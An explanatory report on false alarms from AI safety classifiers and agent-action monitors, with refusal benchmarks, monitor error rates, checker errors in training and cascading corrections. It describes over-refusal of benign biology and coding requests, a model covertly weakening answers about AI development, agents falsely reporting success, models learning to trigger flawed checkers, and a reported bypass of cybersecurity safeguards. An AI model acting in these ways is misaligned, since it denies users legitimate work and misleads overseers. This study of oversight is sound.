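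Adiniaev and colleagues also put the questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of them. Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5's classifier had diverted, fewer than the 46 or so expected by chance. If both systems had been responding to a real hazard, they should have agreed more often than chance. But Gemini may have declined for other reasons, such as a tendency to avoid giving medical advice.

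An anonymous test from the same period, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 15 multiple-choice exam questions from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. The difference between those two subjects could be due to chance with so few questions, but there was no sign that the classifier treated virology as more dangerous than high-school biology. It blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

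Classifiers have also flagged programming work on biological software. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a program that estimates gene activity from RNA sequencing data, in another programming language. The classifier flagged the request at once. Patro had already moved several of the lab's other programs to that language fairly smoothly, mostly with Opus models. The job was programming, but the request presumably contained enough genetics vocabulary to look like biology.

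### Why Anthropic accepted the false alarms

Anthropic accepted the blocks because of the harm that could result if the classifiers missed a dangerous request. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could give someone developing a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere. If a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm only sends the user to another model, the blocking threshold that minimizes expected harm is very low.

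The alternative Anthropic considered was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Falling back to Opus 4.8 was also a mild penalty for many people, since it had been the best Claude model available to the public until that day. The penalty was worse for anyone whose software received a refusal and stopped.

Some requests would be hard to classify even with a much better classifier, because dangerous and beneficial research can look identical. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request to do similar work today might come from a drug company or from a poisoner, and a classifier may be unable to tell which from the wording. Moving the threshold can't solve this. Knowing who is asking can help, and Anthropic now runs a verification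 programme that gives vetted life scientists more permissive safeguards.

This defence works well for requests about toxins and viruses, but poorly for a question about blue lips, because a correct answer could hardly help anyone build a weapon. Blocking such questions was a side effect of releasing the model before Anthropic had a classifier that could tell them apart from dangerous ones, and did not in itself prevent any harm.

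The next change, at the end of June, is harder to justify by the harm a missed request could cause. On June 12, the US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stopped the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

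Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the problem as minor, said that the method had exposed only routine defensive work and that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. If this is right, the additional false alarms did little to hinder attackers. They may still have been worth accepting, because the government lifted the controls on June 30 and people could use the model again the next day.

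### What the August fall shows

Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in August, when Anthropic retrained the classifier under new rules that specified in detail which harmless uses to exempt. Anthropic describes no change to Fable 5, and nothing suggests that people had begun to ask safer questions. Most of the earlier fallbacks therefore resulted from the company's earlier rules about what to flag.

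Suppose the June classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests and the August classifier diverts 150 of them. If the August classifier catches everything Anthropic still wants to restrict, at most 150 of the June diversions were correct under the new rules, a precision of 15% or less. If the August classifier misses some restricted requests, the June classifier's precision may have been higher.

Raising the threshold far enough would also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but by letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says that the new classifier allows more requests and is also better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones. It checked that the classifier would still "generally" respond to harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much better the classifier has become at distinguishing requests, only that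 it allows more of them.

Anthropic's evidence on cybersecurity is better because it covers both harmful requests missed and harmless requests blocked. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in the company's test while blocking far fewer defensive coding sessions than Fable 5's had at launch. Counting only blocked harmless requests would favor another model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose classifiers blocked even less defensive coding but missed some requests to find weaknesses in compiled software. Anthropic wanted to stop those requests because attackers often work without the source code.

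Part of Fable 5.1's improvement came from a rule change rather than greater accuracy. Anthropic decided to let everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, so blocking those searches, which had been correct, became a mistake. To measure false alarms, Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from two earlier models and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. If the grading model misclassified some sessions in the same way as the classifier, the test would undercount false alarms.

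### When the model gets the blame

When a classifier blocks a question, a benchmark may record the block as the model's failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers handled this in June. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. It counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, and the combination ranked first.

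Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores. One included the answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal by Fable 5 as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall index (75.14% against 74.92%), but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

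The two GPQA scores show that little of that fall had to do with the model's knowledge. The gap of 37.6 percentage points consists of questions that the classifier blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 itself answered at most 62.4% of the questions. It got 55.56% of the full set right, which means its accuracy on the questions that reached it was at least 89%. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at science.

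On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through, and Opus 4.8 took over. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much switching models lowered the pass rate.

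Whether a score should count blocked questions depends on its purpose. Someone estimating the underlying model's ability should set them aside. A company choosing a model for chemistry software should count them, because its users would receive the refusals too. Patro's verdict that Fable "is not a useful model" is fair for that company's purpose, at least for that kind of work, even though the complaint is largely about the classifier. A score that counts blocked questions also goes out of date when the developer adjusts the classifier, so a science result from June is weak evidence of what users received after August.

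Testers could find these blocks if they looked, but Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that was meant to be invisible. Willison reports that the model's system card described making answers about developing the most advanced AI models less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and turned these interventions into visible fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Before that, a user who received a deliberately weakened answer would have had good reason to think the model was incompetent, and checking a log of refusals would not have corrected that impression.

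### Over-refusal across developers

Systems from developers other than Anthropic also turn away legitimate work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models from about a dozen developers the same 141 requests for help designing proteins. The study dates from May, before Fable 5. Each set of three requests asked for the same kind of task but named a different target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or a toxin or protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

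Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate. Only a third of the requests concerned human proteins, so a model that refused 95% of all requests must have refused more than 80% of the human-protein requests. Models with the lowest rates often refused hardly anything. In a separate set of 15 requests that any well-aligned model should reject, each tried five times, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 each refused once in 75 attempts.

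Weidener and colleagues measured how well models distinguished risky requests from benign ones using Youden's J, here the share of the riskiest requests that a model refused minus the share of benign requests it refused. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and refused no more of the riskiest requests. Its additional refusals therefore fell on benign requests, although it had little room to improve if the earlier versions already refused nearly all the risky ones.

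Many of these refusals probably came from a classifier rather than the model being tested. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) had the same safety-policy reason, which suggests standard messages from a filter. Across several wordings of the system prompt, refusal rates also varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other developers. A table of refusal rates by model can therefore compare one company's filter with another company's model.

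All of these results depend on who decides what is harmless. Older tests such as XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, rely on their writers' judgement. RefusalBench applies a fixed rule to public databases, which avoids case-by-case judgement but takes account only of the protein, not the purpose. Its riskiest requests still describe legitimate research, so a model loses points for helping a vaccine developer with one of them. Adiniaev and colleagues assumed that ordinary health searches were mostly safe and did not have them checked individually.

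A developer that measures its classifier's false alarms judges them by its own policy. Anthropic now charges for some biology requests that its classifier blocks before the model answers, partly because biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September. Under Anthropic's rules, blocking a virologist's legitimate request is usually correct, so these blocks don't raise the false-positive rate, even though the virologist may be charged for them and would consider them false alarms.

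## AI monitors that raise false alarms

An AI monitor judges what an agent does as it works, whereas a guardrail classifier mostly screens requests and answers. At each step the monitor, usually a language model, receives part of the record, such as the user's instructions and the command the agent is about to run, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If it flags a step, the software can block the action, add a warning to what the agent reads, or pause for a person to review it.

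Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords, and the agent ignores them. The agent has done nothing wrong, so flagging its behaviour would be a false alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that look for harmful content in the conversation with monitors that judge the agent's actions. On attacks of this kind, the content monitors did barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, because the malicious text appeared in both harmful and harmless runs. The action monitors reached 0.99.

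Innocent wording can also mislead a monitor that examines the agent's plans. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, a 2026 study of agents that review their own plans, the monitor halted four of 250 harmless runs. The plans for all four contained cautious language such as "verify user permission before proceeding", which the monitor treated as a sign of danger.

### How Claude Code checks an action

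By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started with an automated check on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The monitor doesn't review many actions. The agent can read and search files without review, and it can also edit files inside the project, because users can inspect those edits later. The monitor does review shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

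The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving a dangerous command. It removes the files and web pages because they may contain planted instructions; a separate program scans them and warns the agent if they look like an attack. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. But a version that saw everything was worse at catching overreaching actions. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest of these actions, but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

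The check begins with a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the monitor examines the same material again, reasoning step by step. Claude Code blocks the action only if this slower review also flags it. The agent then receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, and Claude Code asks the user only after repeated blocks.

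### What the slower review gains and loses

Anthropic tested the check on the 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the slower review cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

To calculate the precision of these blocks, assume, purely for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The results for 100,000 actions would be:

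| | Fast filter alone | With the slower review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Precision | 1% | 17% |

Even with the slower review, about five in six blocks would be wrong. If one action in 100 were dangerous, 68% of blocks would be correct, and if one in 10,000 were, 2% would be.

The slower review prevents about 8,100 false alarms but lets through ten more dangerous actions, which is roughly 780 false alarms prevented for each additional miss. The review is worthwhile unless a miss is more than 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so leaking a company's passwords could easily be that much worse. But many users might switch off a check that blocked one harmless action in twelve.

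Anthropic could have reduced false alarms by making the fast filter less strict instead of adding a review. Under the bell-curve model, cutting them to 0.4% that way would have raised misses to about 41%. The actual miss rate was 17%, which suggests that reasoning made the monitor both less strict and better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Still, misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

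In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the monitor's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

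Anthropic later gave the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. According to the company's August announcement, the monitor then missed 7% of artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12%. The announcement doesn't include a new false-alarm rate, so some of the improvement may have come from the monitor becoming stricter.

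### How small error rates add up

A monitor makes more errors in longer sessions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 10% in a session with 25 harmless checked actions to 33% with 100 and 87% with 500. If Claude Code used only the fast filter, the chance would be 89% even with 25 actions. Longer sessions are also more likely to include misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 17% of those, about 8% of 500-action sessions will include at least one missed dangerous action.

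These figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent. But agents often repeat similar commands, so false alarms probably cluster, which would leave more sessions with none and some with several. Whether or not they cluster, blocks per session are a poor way to compare agents, because an agent that becomes capable of longer tasks will have more blocks per session even if its actions are no more dangerous than before.

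OpenAI uses a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the monitor's workload with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a command can do, and the monitor reviewed the other 720. It denied seven, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. After these denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

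To find out how much the monitor would interfere with users' work, Trębacz and colleagues compared its decisions with those of users. In a sample of requests that users had approved, the monitor approved about 99%. Some of its denials may have been correct rather than false alarms, because people often approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers found. In a separate test on artificial cases of overreach, the monitor caught 90.3%.

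### How monitors compare on benchmarks

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one response that contained misconduct and one that didn't. The misconduct included writing insecure code, adopting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and exploiting loopholes in a task instead of solving it. Models that missed less misconduct tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between misses and false alarms was −0.54).

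For four of the models, they report detailed results with two sets of instructions. One asked only for a verdict, and the other also asked the monitor to quote evidence of any misconduct:

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
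| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |

Three of the four monitors raised many more false alarms when they had to give evidence, although one might expect this requirement to make them accuse less readily. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages monitors to read too much into suspicious-looking passages. For those three models, d′ fell only slightly, so the request mainly made them quicker to accuse. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures, with d′ rising from 0.8 to 1.2.

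These are older, inexpensive models, and current ones may do considerably better. Half the benchmark's responses are faulty. If only one in 1,000 were, and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 420 of Gemini's verdict-only flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, though, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses answer requests designed to elicit misconduct.

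Training a monitor on one kind of misconduct can make it worse at detecting another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%, but it then missed 86% of the cases in which a model had exploited loopholes in a coding task. Training it on wrong answers suggested by users reduced misses in almost every category but raised the false alarm rate to between 64% and 93%.

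### Agents that falsely report success

An airline's AI agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied such false reports in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Advani used the database, rather than the agent's claims, to determine whether each task had succeeded.

Advani trained a simple classifier to spot false reports from patterns of words. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false reports, but half its flags were wrong. When it flagged 20%, it caught 89%, but 69% of its flags were wrong. Only about 7% of the conversations in this test contained a false report, so if a perfect detector had to flag 10% of them, about three in ten of its flags would still have been wrong.

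The best language-model judge caught only 13% of false reports at the same 10% flag rate, but the comparison is unfair because the judge's test material contained far more faults. The fault rate, calculated by multiplying the flag rate by the precision and dividing by the share caught, was about 7% in the classifier's material and 45% in the judge's. When 45% of conversations are faulty, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all conversations can catch no more than 22% of the faults.

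The classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against 0.64, on the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the fault rate. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident, whether or not the task had succeeded. But the classifier depended heavily on the vocabulary of its training material. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the area fell below 0.70.

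### When a flag is worth a person's time

If a person has to investigate each flag, a correct one costs time as well as a wrong one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include this cost in their account of OpenAI's AI code reviewer. They calculate the value of a comment as:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

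Suppose a correct comment saves ten hours of work, checking any comment takes one hour, and a false alarm does another half hour's worth of damage. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 14% chance of being right. If a correct comment saves only five hours, the chance must be more than 27%.

OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a tool that bothers them too often. But it accepts more false alarms from the automated checks it uses while training models to write code, to catch as many mistakes as possible.

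Developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rest aren't all false alarms, since some may be correct but unimportant, and developers may wrongly dismiss others. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher describes several occasions when a comment on the researcher's own code looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of close investigation.

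### False alarms that turned out to be right

Expert graders can make the same mistake when preparing the answers used to test a monitor. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had language models check proofs of olympiad problems that experts had already graded. Their method checks a proof several times, in progressively smaller parts, and rejects it if any check finds an error. A method this strict seems likely to reject many correct proofs.

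They then reread proofs that the experts had marked correct but the models had rejected. (They call these cases false negatives, because they treat a correct proof as the positive result.) The models' objections fell into three groups:

| Model | Serious error in the proof | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
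| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of the apparent false alarms from Gemini 3 Pro, and nearly half of those from GPT-5, were serious errors that the experts had missed. Almost all of the small Qwen model's objections were baseless. A high rate of apparent false alarms can therefore mean that a checker is better than the judgement it is measured against, or much worse, and someone has to read the objections to find out which.

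GPT-5 mini rejected 15% of the proofs marked correct. If the 20 cases in the table are typical, its objections were baseless for only about 3% of all the proofs marked correct. But Huang and colleagues were judging their own method, and whether a minor error should make a proof count as incorrect depends on the grading standard.

Rechecking only the apparent false alarms can also make a monitor look too good, because it leaves out faults that both the monitor and the experts missed. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, avoided this problem by rechecking all 300 items in their test. Their AI auditor judges whether a theorem written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, means the same as the original mathematical text. The recheck changed 56 labels from sound to faulty and none from faulty to sound.

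The auditor had flagged 29 of those 56 items, so with the better labels its false alarms fell from 39 to 10 and its precision rose from 77% to 94%. But it had passed the other 27, so its misses rose from 19 to 46.

Errors in reference answers are common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated checks used in training AI models, cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning as right or wrong. But many apparent false alarms really are false. The review also describes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. The checkers had most often rejected these correct answers over differences in language, formatting or notation.

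*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes each apparent mistake to the model, the grader or the benchmark. A mistake counts against the model only if the problem is well posed, the reference solution is correct and the model's answer is wrong. If the grader rejected a correct answer written in an unfamiliar but equivalent form, the grader is at fault. If the problem leaves out a necessary assumption or the reference solution is wrong, the benchmark is at fault.

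## How one false alarm causes further errors

In a false-positive cascade, one false alarm causes further errors or false alarms. A model may abandon a correct answer because a reviewer rejected it, or a developer may train a model on the reviewer's wrong verdicts. False alarms can also accumulate until a platform suspends an innocent user or reviewers fall behind on the flags that matter.

### Right answers abandoned under criticism

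Researchers measure the first kind of cascade by telling a model that its answer is wrong and asking again. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did this with a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, Qwen switched to the right one in only 12.5% of cases and Llama in 14.0%. A reviewer who called every answer wrong would lower these models' accuracy unless at least three-quarters of their first answers were wrong.

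*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the imbalance shrinks as models grow. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, criticism was about as likely to make a wrong answer right as to make a right answer wrong.

Frontier models differ widely in how they respond when a user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested six of them on arithmetic questions. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Sonnet usually redid the calculation when challenged, and most of its recalculations reached the correct answer. Haiku often changed its answer without showing any new work. Measuring only how often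 each model changes its answer would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's switches to wrong answers.

The effect of criticism also depends on what the critic knows. *Seq@K* (2026) had models revise work that graders scored against a list of criteria. With feedback from a critic that knew the criteria, Claude Opus 4.7 met 77% of the criteria it had failed at first and failed only 2.3% of those it had met. With a critic that didn't know the criteria, it met only 26% of those it had failed, compared with 37% when it simply tried again. The uninformed critic did help the other two models. These figures compare the first attempt with the best one, so they leave out any damage in the other attempts.

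A reviewer can also produce more false alarms just by reviewing the same document again. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the number of real errors found per document from 2.64 to 3.03 and the number of false findings from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight new false findings for each new real one. The reviewer had found the easy errors in the first round, and when asked for more it produced speculative objections.

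### How precise the flags must be

Let g be the probability that a justified flag leads to a repair, and h the probability that an unjustified flag spoils a sound output. If P is the precision of the flags, the expected number of outputs gained per flag is

P × g − (1 − P) × h

This is positive only when

P > h ÷ (g + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. If the overseer's precision is lower than this, acting on its flags does more harm than good, even if it catches many real faults. The formula weights a repaired output and a spoiled one equally, so the required precision is lower if leaving a fault in place is worse than spoiling a sound output.

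In *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026), an AI critic inspected 2,212 images that an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had made from written prompts. When the critic judged an image faulty, it wrote an instruction for a separate AI editor. An automatic detector classified 888 of the images as correct and the other 1,324 as faulty. The critic sent 65 of the correct images for editing, and the editor spoiled 23 of them. The critic also sent 698 of the faulty images, and the editor repaired 226.

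Unjustified edits spoiled an image 35% of the time, while justified edits repaired one only 32% of the time. At those rates, the edits break even when the critic's precision is 52%. Its actual precision was 91%, so the edits produced a net gain of 203 correct images.

Much of that precision came from the generator's poor quality, since 60% of its images were faulty. With the same error rates on a better generator, the critic and editor would do more harm than good once fewer than about 13% of images were faulty. Consistent with this, Agarwal and colleagues found that the critic helped a newer generator less. It raised the benchmark score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.2% to 50.9%, but that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only from 72.0% to 74.1%. A review step that improved an early version of a product may therefore make a later one worse, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

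The break-even precision also differs between models. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, interrupted four models partway through mathematics problems and inserted a note putting confidence in the work so far at 10%. The note didn't explain what might be wrong. The models had instructions to re-examine their earlier steps whenever this figure fell below 50%. Theron compared the results with those for a note that gave 95% confidence:

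| Model | Gain when the last step was wrong | Loss when the work was sound | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% |

A monitor whose flags are right half the time would help the first two models and harm the other two. The figure for Phi-4 is the least certain, because its loss on sound work could be due to chance. All four models are fairly small, and larger ones may respond differently.

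Even for a single model, the break-even precision depends on how the repair works. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, had Qwen2.5-3B revise its answers to mathematics word problems. Under ordinary conditions, it repaired 42% of its wrong answers and spoiled 2% of its right ones, so flags would help if more than about 5% were correct. When the researchers gave it an altered copy of each problem to use while revising, it repaired 32% of the wrong answers and spoiled 79% of the right ones, which raised the break-even precision to 71%. A deployed system could have the same problem if its repair step received outdated or incomplete information.

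### Wrong verdicts as training data

A false alarm during use spoils one answer, but a false alarm during training can change how a model answers many later questions. In a common training method, a model answers the same question several times and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Training then makes the approved kinds of answer more likely. (A false alarm here is a right answer that the checker rejects, which papers on this method usually call a false negative.)

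*Checking the Checkers*, which compares 58 studies of such errors, concludes that the pattern of the errors matters more than how common they are. Random errors mostly slow learning. The strength of the training signal is proportional to Youden's J, and the signal still points in the right direction as long as J is above zero. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the verdicts were right. This tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were wrong.

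When false alarms are systematic, their effect depends on which right answers the checker rejects. If it rejects every right answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there and stops improving. If it rejects only right answers with a certain feature, the model can learn to avoid that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Another model, OLMo, learned to insert repeated words that fooled the language-detection software. Both models then improved at the task itself, after a delay.

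The false-alarm rate in that experiment began near 100% and fell quickly as the models adapted. A developer who watched only the rejections would have seen the problem disappear, even though the checker had not improved and an English-speaking user might now receive answers in Chinese.

Wrong acceptances do much more damage if the model can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* describes a controlled test in which the word "python" triggered a wrong acceptance. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason through the problem. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In contrast, a model couldn't deliberately trigger the wrong acceptances from programming tests that let some bad code through. These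 errors inflated the scores during training but hardly affected performance on other tests.

This difference is a good reason to prefer a strict checker during training, as OpenAI does with its coding models. But a strict checker can still lower a model's performance by raising false alarms. In one comparison, a model trained with ordinary false alarms scored 51.8%, and one trained after researchers had corrected them scored 54.5%.

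The remedies that worked depended on the kind of error:

- For rule-based checkers that reject right answers, developers can ask a small AI model for a second opinion on each rejection. In one study this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower, though the study did not report how often the second model wrongly accepted an answer.
- Developers can also estimate the false-alarm rate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejections, then adjust the training signal to compensate. When answers in certain formats caused the false alarms, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.
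- That adjustment failed when the answer key itself contained wrong answers resembling the model's own mistakes. Only checking the answer key again helped.
- Against wrong acceptances that a model had learned to exploit, researchers had to use a fully reliable checker on every second training step to prevent collapse. The model kept producing the trigger even then.

No remedy has worked against every kind of error. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

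### Penalties and queues that build up

Some overseers impose a penalty each time they flag something and a harsher one after several flags. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 0.4% of harmless posts and suspends any account with five removals in a year. A person who publishes 100 harmless posts a year has less than a one in 10,000 chance of suspension. For a person who publishes 1,000, the chance is about 37%. Neither has broken a rule, but the platform would record the second person as a repeat offender.

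This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody appeals successfully. But errors probably cluster on particular people. Someone who often uses a reclaimed slur, like the Instagram user in Brazil, may trigger the same mistake repeatedly and would then reach the limit much sooner than average. One mistake can also spread across many accounts, as it did with the cartoon that Meta wrongly banned.

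False alarms also add up over a long task, such as a long Claude Code session. In Theron's example, a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, so a run of five sound steps passes without a false alarm only 77% of the time. Theron treats the other 23% of runs as lost, which seems too pessimistic, because a model can receive a false alarm and still finish correctly. Llama-3.1-8B lost 22.8 points after a false alarm, so over five steps it would lose about 5 points on average, which is still substantial.

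False alarms can also delay the response to real faults. Suppose the overseer sends reviewers 80 flags a day, of which 20 are correct. The reviewers can examine 100 a day, so each flag is reviewed promptly. If 40 more false alarms arrive each day, the queue grows by 20 a day. After a month, 600 flags are waiting and a correct one takes six days to reach a reviewer. The overseer catches as many faults as before, but the faults have an extra six days to do damage. If the reviewers rush to catch up, alert fatigue may cause them to dismiss some correct flags.

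### When the overseer's mistakes look like the model's

A cascade is hard to detect afterwards because the record often shows only the final output. Wu, Shen and colleagues trace one example. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated an answer of $75, but the answer passed only four of eight checks, which triggered a revision. In the altered copy of the problem, "every 10 minutes" had become "every 17 minutes". The model revised its answer to $40, which passed six of the eight checks. In a log, this exchange would look like a successful correction, because the reviewer rejected an answer, the model revised it and the reviewer approved the result.

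In 500 problems under these conditions, 70% of the answers were right at first, but only 25% were right after one compulsory round of revision. Nearly three-quarters of the answers that were wrong after revision had originally been right. Someone who graded only the revised answers would put the model's error rate at 75% instead of 30%, and might conclude that the model needed even closer review.

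The model's explanation of its answer is unlikely to reveal the cause. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) looked at cases in which models abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong one. Before seeing the wrong answer, the models gave the right one an average probability of 90% and the wrong one 6%. Afterwards, the probability of the wrong answer rose by 79 percentage points. When asked to justify the change, the models usually gave reasons drawn from the question and didn't mention the text that had influenced them. The new error therefore looks like a confident mistake that the model made on its own.

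Errors of this kind can make the overseer look better. If an auditor decides whether a flag was right by examining the final output, every sound output that the correction spoiled counts as a justified flag. But the method also penalises successful corrections, because a repaired output looks as if it never needed a flag. Both effects appear in the image-editing study:

| Images the critic chose to edit | Judged before editing | Judged after editing |
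|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 698 | 495 |
| Correct | 65 | 268 |
| Apparent precision of the critic | 91% | 65% |

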